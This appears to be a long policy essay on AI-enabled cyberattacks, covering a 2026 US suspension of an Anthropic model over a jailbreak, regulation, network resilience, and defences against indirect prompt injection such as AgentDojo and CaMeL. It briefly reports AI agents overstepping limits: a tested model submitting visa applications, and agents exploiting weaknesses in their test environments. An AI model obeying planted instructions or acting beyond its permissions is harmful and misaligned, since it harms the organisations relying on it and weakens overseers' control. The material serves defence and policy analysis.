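Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

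On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow.

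Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The order used export controls, which are rules on sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. HEAL Security says it relied on a power over emerging technologies and on a rule about products that foreign military intelligence might use. Without a licence, Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

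On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their talks had made "significant progress". By then Anthropic had been working with the government on the new classifier to block Amazon's technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

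The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to avoid the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of discussion. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no details. These accounts are compatible if officials made their demands by phone, before anyone had agreed how serious the problem was.

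Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report that Nolan cites. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in conversations with the company.

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, export controls could do little to keep this ability from China. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government placed no similar controls on OpenAI, even though the same jailbreak technique worked on GPT-5.5.

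An administration official answered this by telling Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic was judging the jailbreak by what it had already produced, while the government was concerned about what it might produce next from a more capable model. That concern was reasonable, since British testers had jailbroken the launch version of Fable 5 within hours, although they never got it to complete a long attack.

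According to Anthropic, however, CAISI praised even the old safeguards. If that is true, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of safeguards that another part had considered too weak to leave on the market.

Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that dozens of security specialists opposed the order in an open letter, warning that it would slow down the people who find and fix flaws. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton administration, thought the real aim was to stop everyone from using the model, including Americans. He argued that this could harm US security, since attackers can enter American networks through a weaker partner abroad. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey called the order a "very blunt instrument" and feared it would push customers towards Chinese models.

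The dispute was hard to settle because developers and governments had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic pointed out afterwards that governments had no shared standard for when to act. The company could call the jailbreak minor while the government called it a threat to national security, and neither had to explain how it reached that conclusion. Other developers also couldn't tell which flaw would get their own models withdrawn.

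The severity scale that Anthropic later drafted with its partners would help, but it won't settle a dispute with a government if developers do the scoring. An independent body would have to score each jailbreak, and the rules would have to state in advance the consequences of each score. For example, the rules might give a developer a week to fix a moderate jailbreak and allow immediate suspension for a critical one.

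### The rules now in place

The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026. The two US federal measures are voluntary for developers, while the European and state laws are binding.

| Rule | What it asks of developers on cyber misuse | Status | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | They may let the government examine models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days | In force, but the details of the review are secret | No penalty |
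| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Monitor cyber risks, check the controls, hire an outside auditor and report to the board | Six companies have signed; the first deadlines fall on 31 December | No penalty |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | Duties apply since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
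| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar plan; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for repeat violations |

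### Voluntary review in Washington

Ten days before the Fable 5 controls, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House). It provides for secret tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

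The relevant section of the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 under a different law, and the official who spoke to Axios said any future model that exceeded Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the system as voluntary in form but backed by substantial new institutions. Developers that saw what happened to Fable 5 may not feel free to skip the review.

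Outsiders cannot easily judge the review because the government has kept the procedure secret. The White House went through a draft with leading developers on 4 August but had no plans to publish it, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers are unhappy about the secrecy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to release the text.

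The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass them. That reason doesn't justify hiding who takes part, how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the result.

### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

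The companies agreed the accord's first deadlines when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on its compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

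The accord deals more directly with accidents than with misuse. Companies promise to monitor cyber risks in general, but their most specific cyber commitment is to ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The task force's first action, in October, had a similar focus. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force told companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications.

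Misuse may get more attention in a report that the White House's AI task force has commissioned on AI risks, including those to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to do its work.

### Binding law in Europe and two American states

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with systemic risk, meaning those that could do serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. Developers must test such models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

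*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act gives little attention to malicious misuse of agents. The accompanying code of practice is much more demanding and lists help with cyberattacks among the risks that developers must assess. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that regulators have the expertise and money to supervise agents. The EU has postponed its separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

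The Act also has a procedure, which the Fable 5 case lacked. The European Commission can demand information, examine a model itself or through independent experts, and discuss remedies with the developer. It can then ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine it for refusing. This is slower than sending a letter, and the Commission has yet to show that it can act in an emergency, but developers know the steps in advance.

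California's law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. One incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002's operators approved the important steps, so their campaign would probably fall outside the definition, and the theft of 200,000 patients' records would be far too small to qualify. The law helps against ordinary misuse mainly indirectly, by fining developers that break their published safety plans. New York's law follows California's closely but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

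Both state laws are politically vulnerable. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that an earlier order set up a Justice Department task force on AI litigation as part of a campaign against state rules. The White House has also proposed a federal law to override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but Congress has not passed it.

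### Government testers and assessors inside companies

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute do much of the technical work behind these decisions. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Government testers can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers and don't profit from a launch.

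Neither institute can block a release. The British one also relies on developers for early access, which Anthropic refused for Mythos 5.1. A law could make access compulsory for any model above a threshold. This would be a modest change, since the leading developers already provide access to most of their models voluntarily.

Testing a model for a few days or weeks reveals little about how a company makes decisions. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR and three other organisations. An assessor inside the company could notice that managers had overruled a warning or shortened a test, which an outside tester would probably never learn.

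The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, however, because those examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and can remove some information before publication. The auditors under the White House accord will have a similar weakness, since the companies hire them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one because a company can choose a lenient auditor if nobody sets standards for them.

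### Can governments use this power well?

Critics see the Fable 5 case as proof that officials will use such power arbitrarily. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, though Sacks denied that this was connected to the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish". Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the US has no set process for approving leading models.

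This is a strong objection to how the government used its power, but not to the power itself. Anthropic, which lost the most from the order, still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could allow emergency orders. For instance, it might let officials suspend a model for a few days if they gave written reasons and showed the developer their evidence, and require them to convince an independent panel before extending the suspension.

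A ban also suddenly takes a useful tool away from defenders. The British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals and companies were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Scientific American cites Mozilla, which had used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. That example slightly overstates what defenders lost in June, because the order did not cover Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and Fable 5's safeguards already blocked most searches for vulnerabilities. The suspension of Mythos 5 probably hurt defenders more than the loss of Fable 5.

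The government could reduce this harm by exempting vetted defenders from a ban. It did so belatedly on 26 June, when it restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The developers' lists of verified users would make it easier to exempt defenders from the start. Foreign partners had to wait longer, although Swire's point about weaker partners abroad is a reason to include them. Several European politicians concluded that their countries need their own AI models, which would leave Washington with less control over who uses the best ones.

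Voluntary promises have the opposite weakness, because nobody can enforce them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets developers define the scope of their own oversight. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open. The accord's supporters can reasonably point out that it took effect while Congress was stalled, and that its text leaves room for later laws.

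A public promise can also have unintended legal force. California is already suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading people about its testing, and a company that announces an audit and then skips it could face a similar claim. Such lawsuits enforce safety rules only indirectly, and they do nothing about a company that promises little. A voluntary accord therefore can't solve the problem of the two developers with similar models, because the one that wants to release early can stay out.

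Even a binding law would have limited reach. The EU can fine a foreign company that sells in Europe but has little power over one that doesn't, and no government can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Woodward warns that with an outright ban, "people will find other ways around it". The United States had a similar experience with encryption. It treated encryption as a weapon and restricted its export in the early 1990s, then loosened many of the controls later that decade.

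Rules on open-weight models are most useful before release, when the developer still has the only copy. A country could require the same capability tests for an open-weight model as for a hosted one, but set a stricter threshold for release because nobody can withdraw the model later. The rules would bind only developers in the country's jurisdiction, so an attacker could still download a model from somewhere else.

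## The case for systems that withstand and recover from attack

Some attackers will always have capable AI agents, because nobody can recall an open-weight model and no developer catches every misuse of a hosted one. Supporters of resilience therefore argue for securing networks, since a defense that keeps intruders out works whichever model they use. The network's owner also doesn't need to know whether a spy, a criminal or a badly run test is behind the attack.

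So far, agents have made attacks faster and more numerous but not very different. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to numerous intrusions in which attackers used ready-made scaffolding that lets an agent run several stages of an attack. The victims included federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) concludes that these tools change neither attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target. If that is right, the measures that security teams have long recommended still work, and the main problem is that many organisations have not adopted them.

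The speed of an attack affects which measures matter most. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide for organisations that run essential services, cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get beyond the first system they reached. Another firm found that in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated, data theft began within about 72 minutes. Both firms benefit from alarming figures, but even if the true times were twice as long, a defence that relies on someone reading an alert and phoning a manager would often be too late.

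### One stolen password in two hospitals

A single stolen password can do serious damage. In 2024 criminals paralysed Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims across the United States. Andrew Witty, who ran its parent company, told Congress that the criminals had used stolen login details to enter through a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. They spent nine days inside the company's systems before locking them.

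Suppose a criminal buys a hospital billing clerk's password and gives it to an agent, with instructions to steal patients' records and then lock the hospital's files for ransom. The table shows how this hypothetical attack would unfold at two hospitals.

| Stage | Weak network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | The password is enough | The clerk also needs a security key, so the password alone is useless |
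| Staying logged in | A session lasts 30 days | A session lasts eight hours, and opening patients' records requires a fresh login |
| Gaining wider powers | The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder | Administrators receive extra powers for an hour at a time, so there is no lasting password to find |
| Reaching other machines | The clerk's computer can connect to every server | The clerk's computer can reach the billing program but not the patient database or the backups |
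| Copying data | 200,000 records leave overnight and nobody notices | The database can send data only to approved addresses, and a large transfer sets off an alert |
| Hiding the traces | The agent deletes the logs | A separate system keeps copies that the hospital's ordinary administrators can't alter |
| Locking the files | The agent locks the backups as well | Software disconnects the affected machines, and an offline backup survives |
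| Recovery | Staff spend weeks rebuilding the systems | Staff restore the main systems in two days, using a procedure they have practised |

In the strong network, the attack fails at the first stage. The clerk's security key holds a secret code that never leaves it. At each login, the hospital's website sends a random number, and the key uses the code to sign that number together with the website's address. If a deceptive email leads the clerk to a fake site, the signature contains the fake address, so the real site rejects it. A six-digit code from a phone is less secure, because the clerk can type it into the fake site and the attacker can immediately use it on the real one.

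The later measures matter if the criminal gets around the login, for example by taking over a session that the clerk has already opened. A website gives each logged-in browser a token, a piece of data that lets the user open new pages without logging in again. Someone who copies the token can skip the login. Short sessions limit how long a copied token works, but eight hours is still plenty of time for an agent, so the hospital must also be able to end a session early. The FBI warns that blocking an account's new logins may leave its open sessions running, and suggests testing this with a practice account. It also recommends checking the accounts that programs use to connect to each other, since an intruder may have taken their keys too.

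Next, the divided network keeps the agent away from the most valuable systems. This protection tends to weaken as new equipment and suppliers need connections and staff forget to remove the old ones. If the agent finds a way across, quick isolation limits the damage. If it reaches another machine every five minutes, the hospital has about two more machines to clean when software disconnects it after ten minutes, and about 12 when a technician disconnects it after an hour.

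Backups can restore files that an intruder has locked or deleted, but they can't make copied records secret again, so the hospital must stop data theft at the earlier stages. In a ransom attack, a hospital that backs up once a night can still lose a day's records. If the intruder has been inside for a month, recent backups may contain the same hidden account, so staff need older copies too. They also need to know which systems to restore first.

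Several imperfect barriers can add up to a strong defence. Suppose an attack has to pass four barriers, and each independently stops 70% of attempts. Only 0.8% of attempts would succeed (0.3⁴). But an agent can keep trying with little effort, and after 100 attempts on the same hospital, the chance of at least one success would be about 56%. If the hospital noticed the activity and shut the attacker out after ten attempts, the chance would be about 8%. These figures are invented, and real barriers often fail together, for instance when one administrator's account can switch them all off. The example still illustrates why detection matters even in a well-protected network, and why CISA tells defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools.

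### Building agents that do little harm if an attacker hijacks them

Even if a hospital protects its logins, an attacker can still get in through its AI agents. Suppose the hospital runs an agent that reads patients' emails and books their appointments. An attacker could hijack the agent by hiding instructions in an email, a technique called indirect prompt injection. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

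Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but nobody can guarantee that a model always will. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against agents, advises operators to assume that a model may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it. They should therefore check the model's output before acting on it, as they would check code from a stranger. DIGIT reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone to control an agent.

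Operators can instead limit what a hijacked agent is able to do. This is the main idea of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with government agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In one of its examples, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's powers. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, while the logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its job.

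The table applies the guidance's main measures to the hospital's booking agent. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access it needs for its task.

| Measure | How the hospital applies it | What a hijacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can read the appointments mailbox and change the calendar, but can't open medical records | Move or cancel appointments |
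| Separate identity | The agent has its own account, with keys that expire after each job | Misuse the account until the hospital closes it, which locks out no staff |
| Isolated execution | The agent runs on a temporary machine that can contact only a short list of addresses | Misuse the addresses on the list |
| Human approval | A receptionist must approve the cancellation of more than five appointments | Make smaller changes, or get a careless receptionist's approval |
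| Records and rollback | A log that the agent can't edit links each action to the email behind it, and staff can restore yesterday's calendar | Cause confusion until somebody notices |

Human approval is the easiest of these measures to overuse. A receptionist who has to approve 300 actions a day will soon stop reading them, so the hospital should require approval only for actions that are hard or impossible to undo. ASD's ACSC gives deleting critical records and resetting systems as examples. It also insists that the people who design or run the system decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision could be persuaded not to ask for approval.

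The US agencies NIST (the national standards institute), NSA and CISA give developers related advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which covers agents that act outside their instructions during training and testing. The guidance recommends least privilege, a strict list of permitted network addresses and a fast way to shut an agent down. It also tells developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, as OpenAI's did before they reached Hugging Face. The agencies do not count prompt injection as the primary cause of such incidents, because a hijacked agent is following somebody's instructions. Most of the same barriers would still contain a hijacked agent.

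Standards for agents' identities are less developed. In spring 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre was still collecting comments on a possible project to show how organisations can identify agents and control their access, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*. A company that follows the Australian-led guidance today has to work out many of the technical details itself.

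### How well such designs work in tests

Researchers have measured both how much protection these defences offer and how much useful work they prevent. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in which an agent handles work such as emails, bank payments and travel bookings. In 629 test cases, they planted instructions for a different, harmful goal in the material the agent had to read. With no attack and no added defence, GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed 69% of the tasks. The strongest attack achieved its goal in about 58% of cases.

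A detector that scanned incoming material for planted instructions cut the attack's success rate to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only 41% of its tasks when nobody was attacking. Another defence made the agent choose the tools it needed before reading any untrusted material, then removed the rest. This brought the success rate below 8% without making the agent less useful, which is good evidence for least privilege. However, in about a sixth of the test cases, the tools needed for the legitimate task were enough to carry out the attack.

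Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) took the idea further with a system called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a fixed plan. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against security rules. A planted instruction might corrupt an address that the second model extracts from an email, but it can't add a step to the plan. A rule can also block a confidential file from being sent to that address.

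On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a provable guarantee that its security rules held, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. It also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. These drawbacks seem acceptable for an agent that makes payments, but probably not for one that summarises the news. The guarantee covers only what the rules cover, so an attacker could still plant false information in a summary. Somebody also has to write sensible rules for each tool.

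Defences that depend on the model's judgement have done worse against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. AgentDojo's 8% for the detector is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who has studied it. CaMeL's separation of planning from reading should hold up better, because persuading a model doesn't give it access to a tool it lacks.

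### Letting software respond without waiting for a person

If an intruder can reach a second machine in half an hour, some defensive actions have to happen automatically. An agent could spot the intrusion in the hospital, compare it with normal activity and disconnect the clerk's computer before anyone wakes up. But it might disconnect the wrong thing. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. The outage showed how much harm a defensive tool can do when it runs on millions of computers with extensive powers, although no AI agent caused it.

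Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, describe two ways an automated defender could make a similar mistake. In one, staff are moving files on an important server as planned. The defender sees large numbers of files changing names, assumes this is ransomware and cuts the server off, so customers lose a service. In the other, a maintenance fault makes the organisation's clocks drift, and the codes that staff use to log in stop working. The defender mistakes the failed logins for an attack and locks everybody out. Both scenarios are invented, and the researchers did not measure how often such errors happen.

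An attacker could also cause a false alarm deliberately. If the hospital's software shuts down the patient database whenever it detects signs of ransomware, a criminal could cut staff off from patient records just by imitating those signs.

A calculation helps to decide which actions to automate. If a wrong shutdown costs *C* and a correct one prevents damage of *D*, shutting down is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack exceeds *C* / (*C* + *D*). If disconnecting the clerk's laptop by mistake would cost $100 and leaving an intruder there would cost $50,000, the hospital should disconnect it even when the chance of a real attack is only 0.2%. If wrongly shutting down the patient database would cost $500,000 and a real attack would cost $2 million, the threshold rises to 20%. When a mistake could kill someone, a person who understands the affected treatment should decide.

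Actions that are easy to undo do better under the formula, since a quick reversal makes *C* smaller. The FBI likewise advises organisations to start with narrow, reversible protections and to decide in advance who can act without waiting for approval. The people responsible for an essential service should keep control of any action that could interrupt it, and write down beforehand when they would take the service offline. For some industrial systems, a restricted mode in which only known users can connect is safer than a complete stop.

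Kang and colleagues propose a more formal version of this, based on rules that let self-driving cars drive themselves only in approved conditions. They define the permitted zone as a subset of *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*, where *A* is the type of system, *T* the time, *D* the sensitivity of the data and *P* the response. The defender may act only if the whole combination is in that subset. It might be allowed to isolate a test machine on an ordinary day, but not to cancel every employee's login during maintenance. Such limits could have prevented both of their hypothetical accidents, provided someone had told the system about the file move and the maintenance.

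Under their framework, an organisation would also measure human oversight by running drills to estimate the probability that a qualified person can override the system within a set time. It would have to rehearse undoing each reversible action and have at least two independent ways to halt the defender. Suppose someone at the hospital can step in within five minutes in 95% of weekday drills but only 40% of Sunday-night drills. Oversight is then weakest when automatic defence is most useful, which is a good reason to allow only easily reversible actions at night.

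Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, apply similar limits to power grids, where an automated defender may have to isolate part of a network within milliseconds. The defender could block traffic or cut off a compromised section, but could not alter the protective relays that disconnect faulty equipment. It would have to ask a person or reduce its own powers if an action lasted too long, its confidence fell, the risk rose or the effects reached another operator. The last condition matters because isolating a substation in one country can disturb the electricity supply in a neighbouring country. Like Kang and colleagues, they propose a design but have not tested whether it stops attacks.

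Britain plans to go further. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a proposed system of agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly, some agents would look for flaws and others would defend against them, possibly without human intervention. The NCSC is behind this plan, yet it also co-wrote the guidance that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks. Both positions are defensible if the national system has much better testing and supervision than an ordinary company could provide. But the system will need wide access to sensitive networks, so a hijacked agent could do more damage than most intruders.

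Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. Chismon borrows security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. A criminal whose agent accidentally crashes a hospital server has lost little, but the hospital's own security team may need doctors, managers and suppliers to agree before it restarts the same machine.

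### Who should pay?

The strongest objection to resilience is that it is unfair. Attackers and careless developers cause the damage, but a hospital has to buy security keys, divide its network and pay people to watch it. Governments that concentrate on resilience may also blame victims for being weak. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. That is a reasonable criticism of a profitable company that has ignored old equipment for years, but a small charity may never have had the money to replace its own.

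Watching a network around the clock is expensive. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one person on duty takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. At $100,000 each, five would cost $500,000 a year. Louis Eichenbaum of the security firm ColorTokens points out in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) that a rural hospital or water utility may have only a handful of IT staff and nobody checking alerts at night. John Strand, who owns another security firm, expects demand for experienced professionals to rise sharply, and their pay with it. Small organisations would then find it even harder to hire anyone.

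One reply is that software makers should build basic security into their products. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the emails of senior US officials. The State Department noticed because it had paid extra for detailed logs, and Microsoft later gave more customers those logs at no extra charge. Secure defaults like this help customers who know little about security and would never have bought it separately. Britain applied the same principle in law in 2024, when it banned easily guessed default passwords on internet-connected consumer devices.

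From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell digital products in a secure default configuration and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. This moves costs to the companies best able to fix a product for everybody, though customers will pay part of the cost through higher prices. The Act won't quickly help a hospital full of old equipment, because most of the law's duties apply only to products that reach the market after that date. It also excludes medical devices, which have their own rules.

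Shared services can reduce the remaining cost. If 25 small hospitals split the cost of the $500,000 monitoring team, each would pay $20,000 a year. Eichenbaum and Harry Thomas of Frenos, which also sells security products, want the US government to help fund shared monitoring and regional teams that respond to attacks. Their industry would gain from this spending, but the proposal has a sound economic basis. A poorly protected supplier also endangers its customers, so it will tend to spend too little on security if it considers only its own losses. CISA already scans the internet-facing systems of government agencies and critical infrastructure operators for free.

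Outside help still has to fit local conditions. Thomas notes that whoever receives an alert at a small water utility at two in the morning may have to work out what they can disconnect without cutting off the water. A remote monitoring team can recognise an intrusion, but it won't know which old computer controls a pump. The utility needs money for training and practice as well as monitoring.

Sharing protection also creates a larger target. In one attack cited by the FBI, intruders used their access to a single provider to try to log in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. A company that monitors hundreds of hospitals needs some access to all of them. A government that pays for shared protection should therefore require the provider to keep its customers separate, limit its own powers over their networks and let each customer cut the connection.

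## Can responsibility be assigned quickly enough to deter?

A hospital can lock out an intruder without knowing who it is, but nobody can sanction, charge or sue an unknown person. Holding people responsible therefore depends on attribution. It also depends on incentives, since the threat of punishment or a lawsuit prevents an attack only if it changes what spies, criminals and companies do beforehand. The problem with incentives existed long before AI, but AI agents have made attribution harder in some ways and easier in others.

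### How investigators identify an attacker

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide for members of the US Congress, describes how government investigators work out who was behind an attack. They first examine the methods, any malware, and what the intruder did. They then trace the servers used, ask who would have wanted to attack this victim, and compare their findings with outside research. Finally, they state how confident they are. High confidence means they have no reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but other explanations remain possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

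The guide also ranks public claims by authority. A court's finding of guilt comes first, followed by an indictment and then an official statement. Claims by security companies rank lower, partly because these companies usually can't see secret intelligence. A victim's suspicion ranks near the bottom. By this standard, Anthropic's judgement that China sponsored GTG-1002 ranks below an official statement, though it rests on records that no government had at the time.

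CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) explains that investigators have for decades associated sophisticated operations with states and crude ones with amateurs or petty criminals. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because agents now do work that used to require a skilled team. In one case from the report, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14.

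A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose states carry out 20% of the attacks an investigator sees, and 80% of state attacks look sophisticated but only 8% of other attacks do. The chance that a state is behind a sophisticated-looking attack is then about 71%. If agents raise the share of other attacks that look sophisticated from 8% to 60%, that chance falls to 25%, even though the investigator sees the same evidence.

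Agents can weaken other clues too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator whose agents rebuilt the malware whenever a security product recognised it, so investigators could not rely on a fixed signature. Several other groups used scaffolding that anyone can download, so finding the same tools in two attacks is weak evidence that the same group was behind both. Anthropic still linked the Russian-speaking operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The choice of victims helped, since the operator concentrated on Ukraine and the rest of Europe and repeatedly targeted suppliers of military drone technology.

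Anthropic's claim about sophistication also comes from a small number of cases that it chose because they were unusual. These cases establish that some individuals can now run campaigns that look like a state's, but not how often this happens, which an investigator would need to know to do the calculation properly.

### What developers' records add

Attackers who use a hosted model send their requests to its developer, which creates a new and sometimes very good source of evidence. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. An investigator with only a victim's logs would have been very unlikely to learn any of this.

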